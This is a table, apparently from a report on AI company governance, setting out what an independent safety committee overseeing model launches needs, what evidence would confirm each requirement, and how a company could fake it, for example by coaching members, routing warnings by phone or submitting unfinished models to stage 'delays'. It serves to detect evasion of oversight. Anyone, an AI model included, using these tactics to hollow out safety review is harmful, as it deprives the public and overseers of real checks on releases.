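| Requirement | Evidence that would confirm it | Public now? | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from revenue and the chief executive | Each member's jobs, shareholdings and social ties, and who proposed them | Partly: main jobs, and some business ties from court documents | Disclose only the ties that the legal definition covers |
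| Expertise in model evaluation | Members' experience with safety tests, and their scores on reports with planted faults | Partly: careers but no scores | Appoint a famous researcher who rarely attends, or coach members for the test |
| Direct access to raw results and staff | An independent check of how many randomly chosen warnings reached the committee, and when | No: only the chair's formal right to information | Tell staff to raise serious concerns by phone, so the records contain only minor ones |
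| Power to make a delay hold | The contract, the number of reviews and delays, and a delay that management opposed but obeyed | Partly: the agreements' terms and two formal requests, without the number of reviews | Submit unfinished models so that the committee can "delay" them |
| Time to review | The dates on which the committee received each complete file and the model launched | No | Start the clock when the committee receives an incomplete draft |
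| Protection for staff who report problems | Complaints that reached the committee, and its decisions on dismissals of testers | No | Pressure testers to resign, so that no dismissal needs review |
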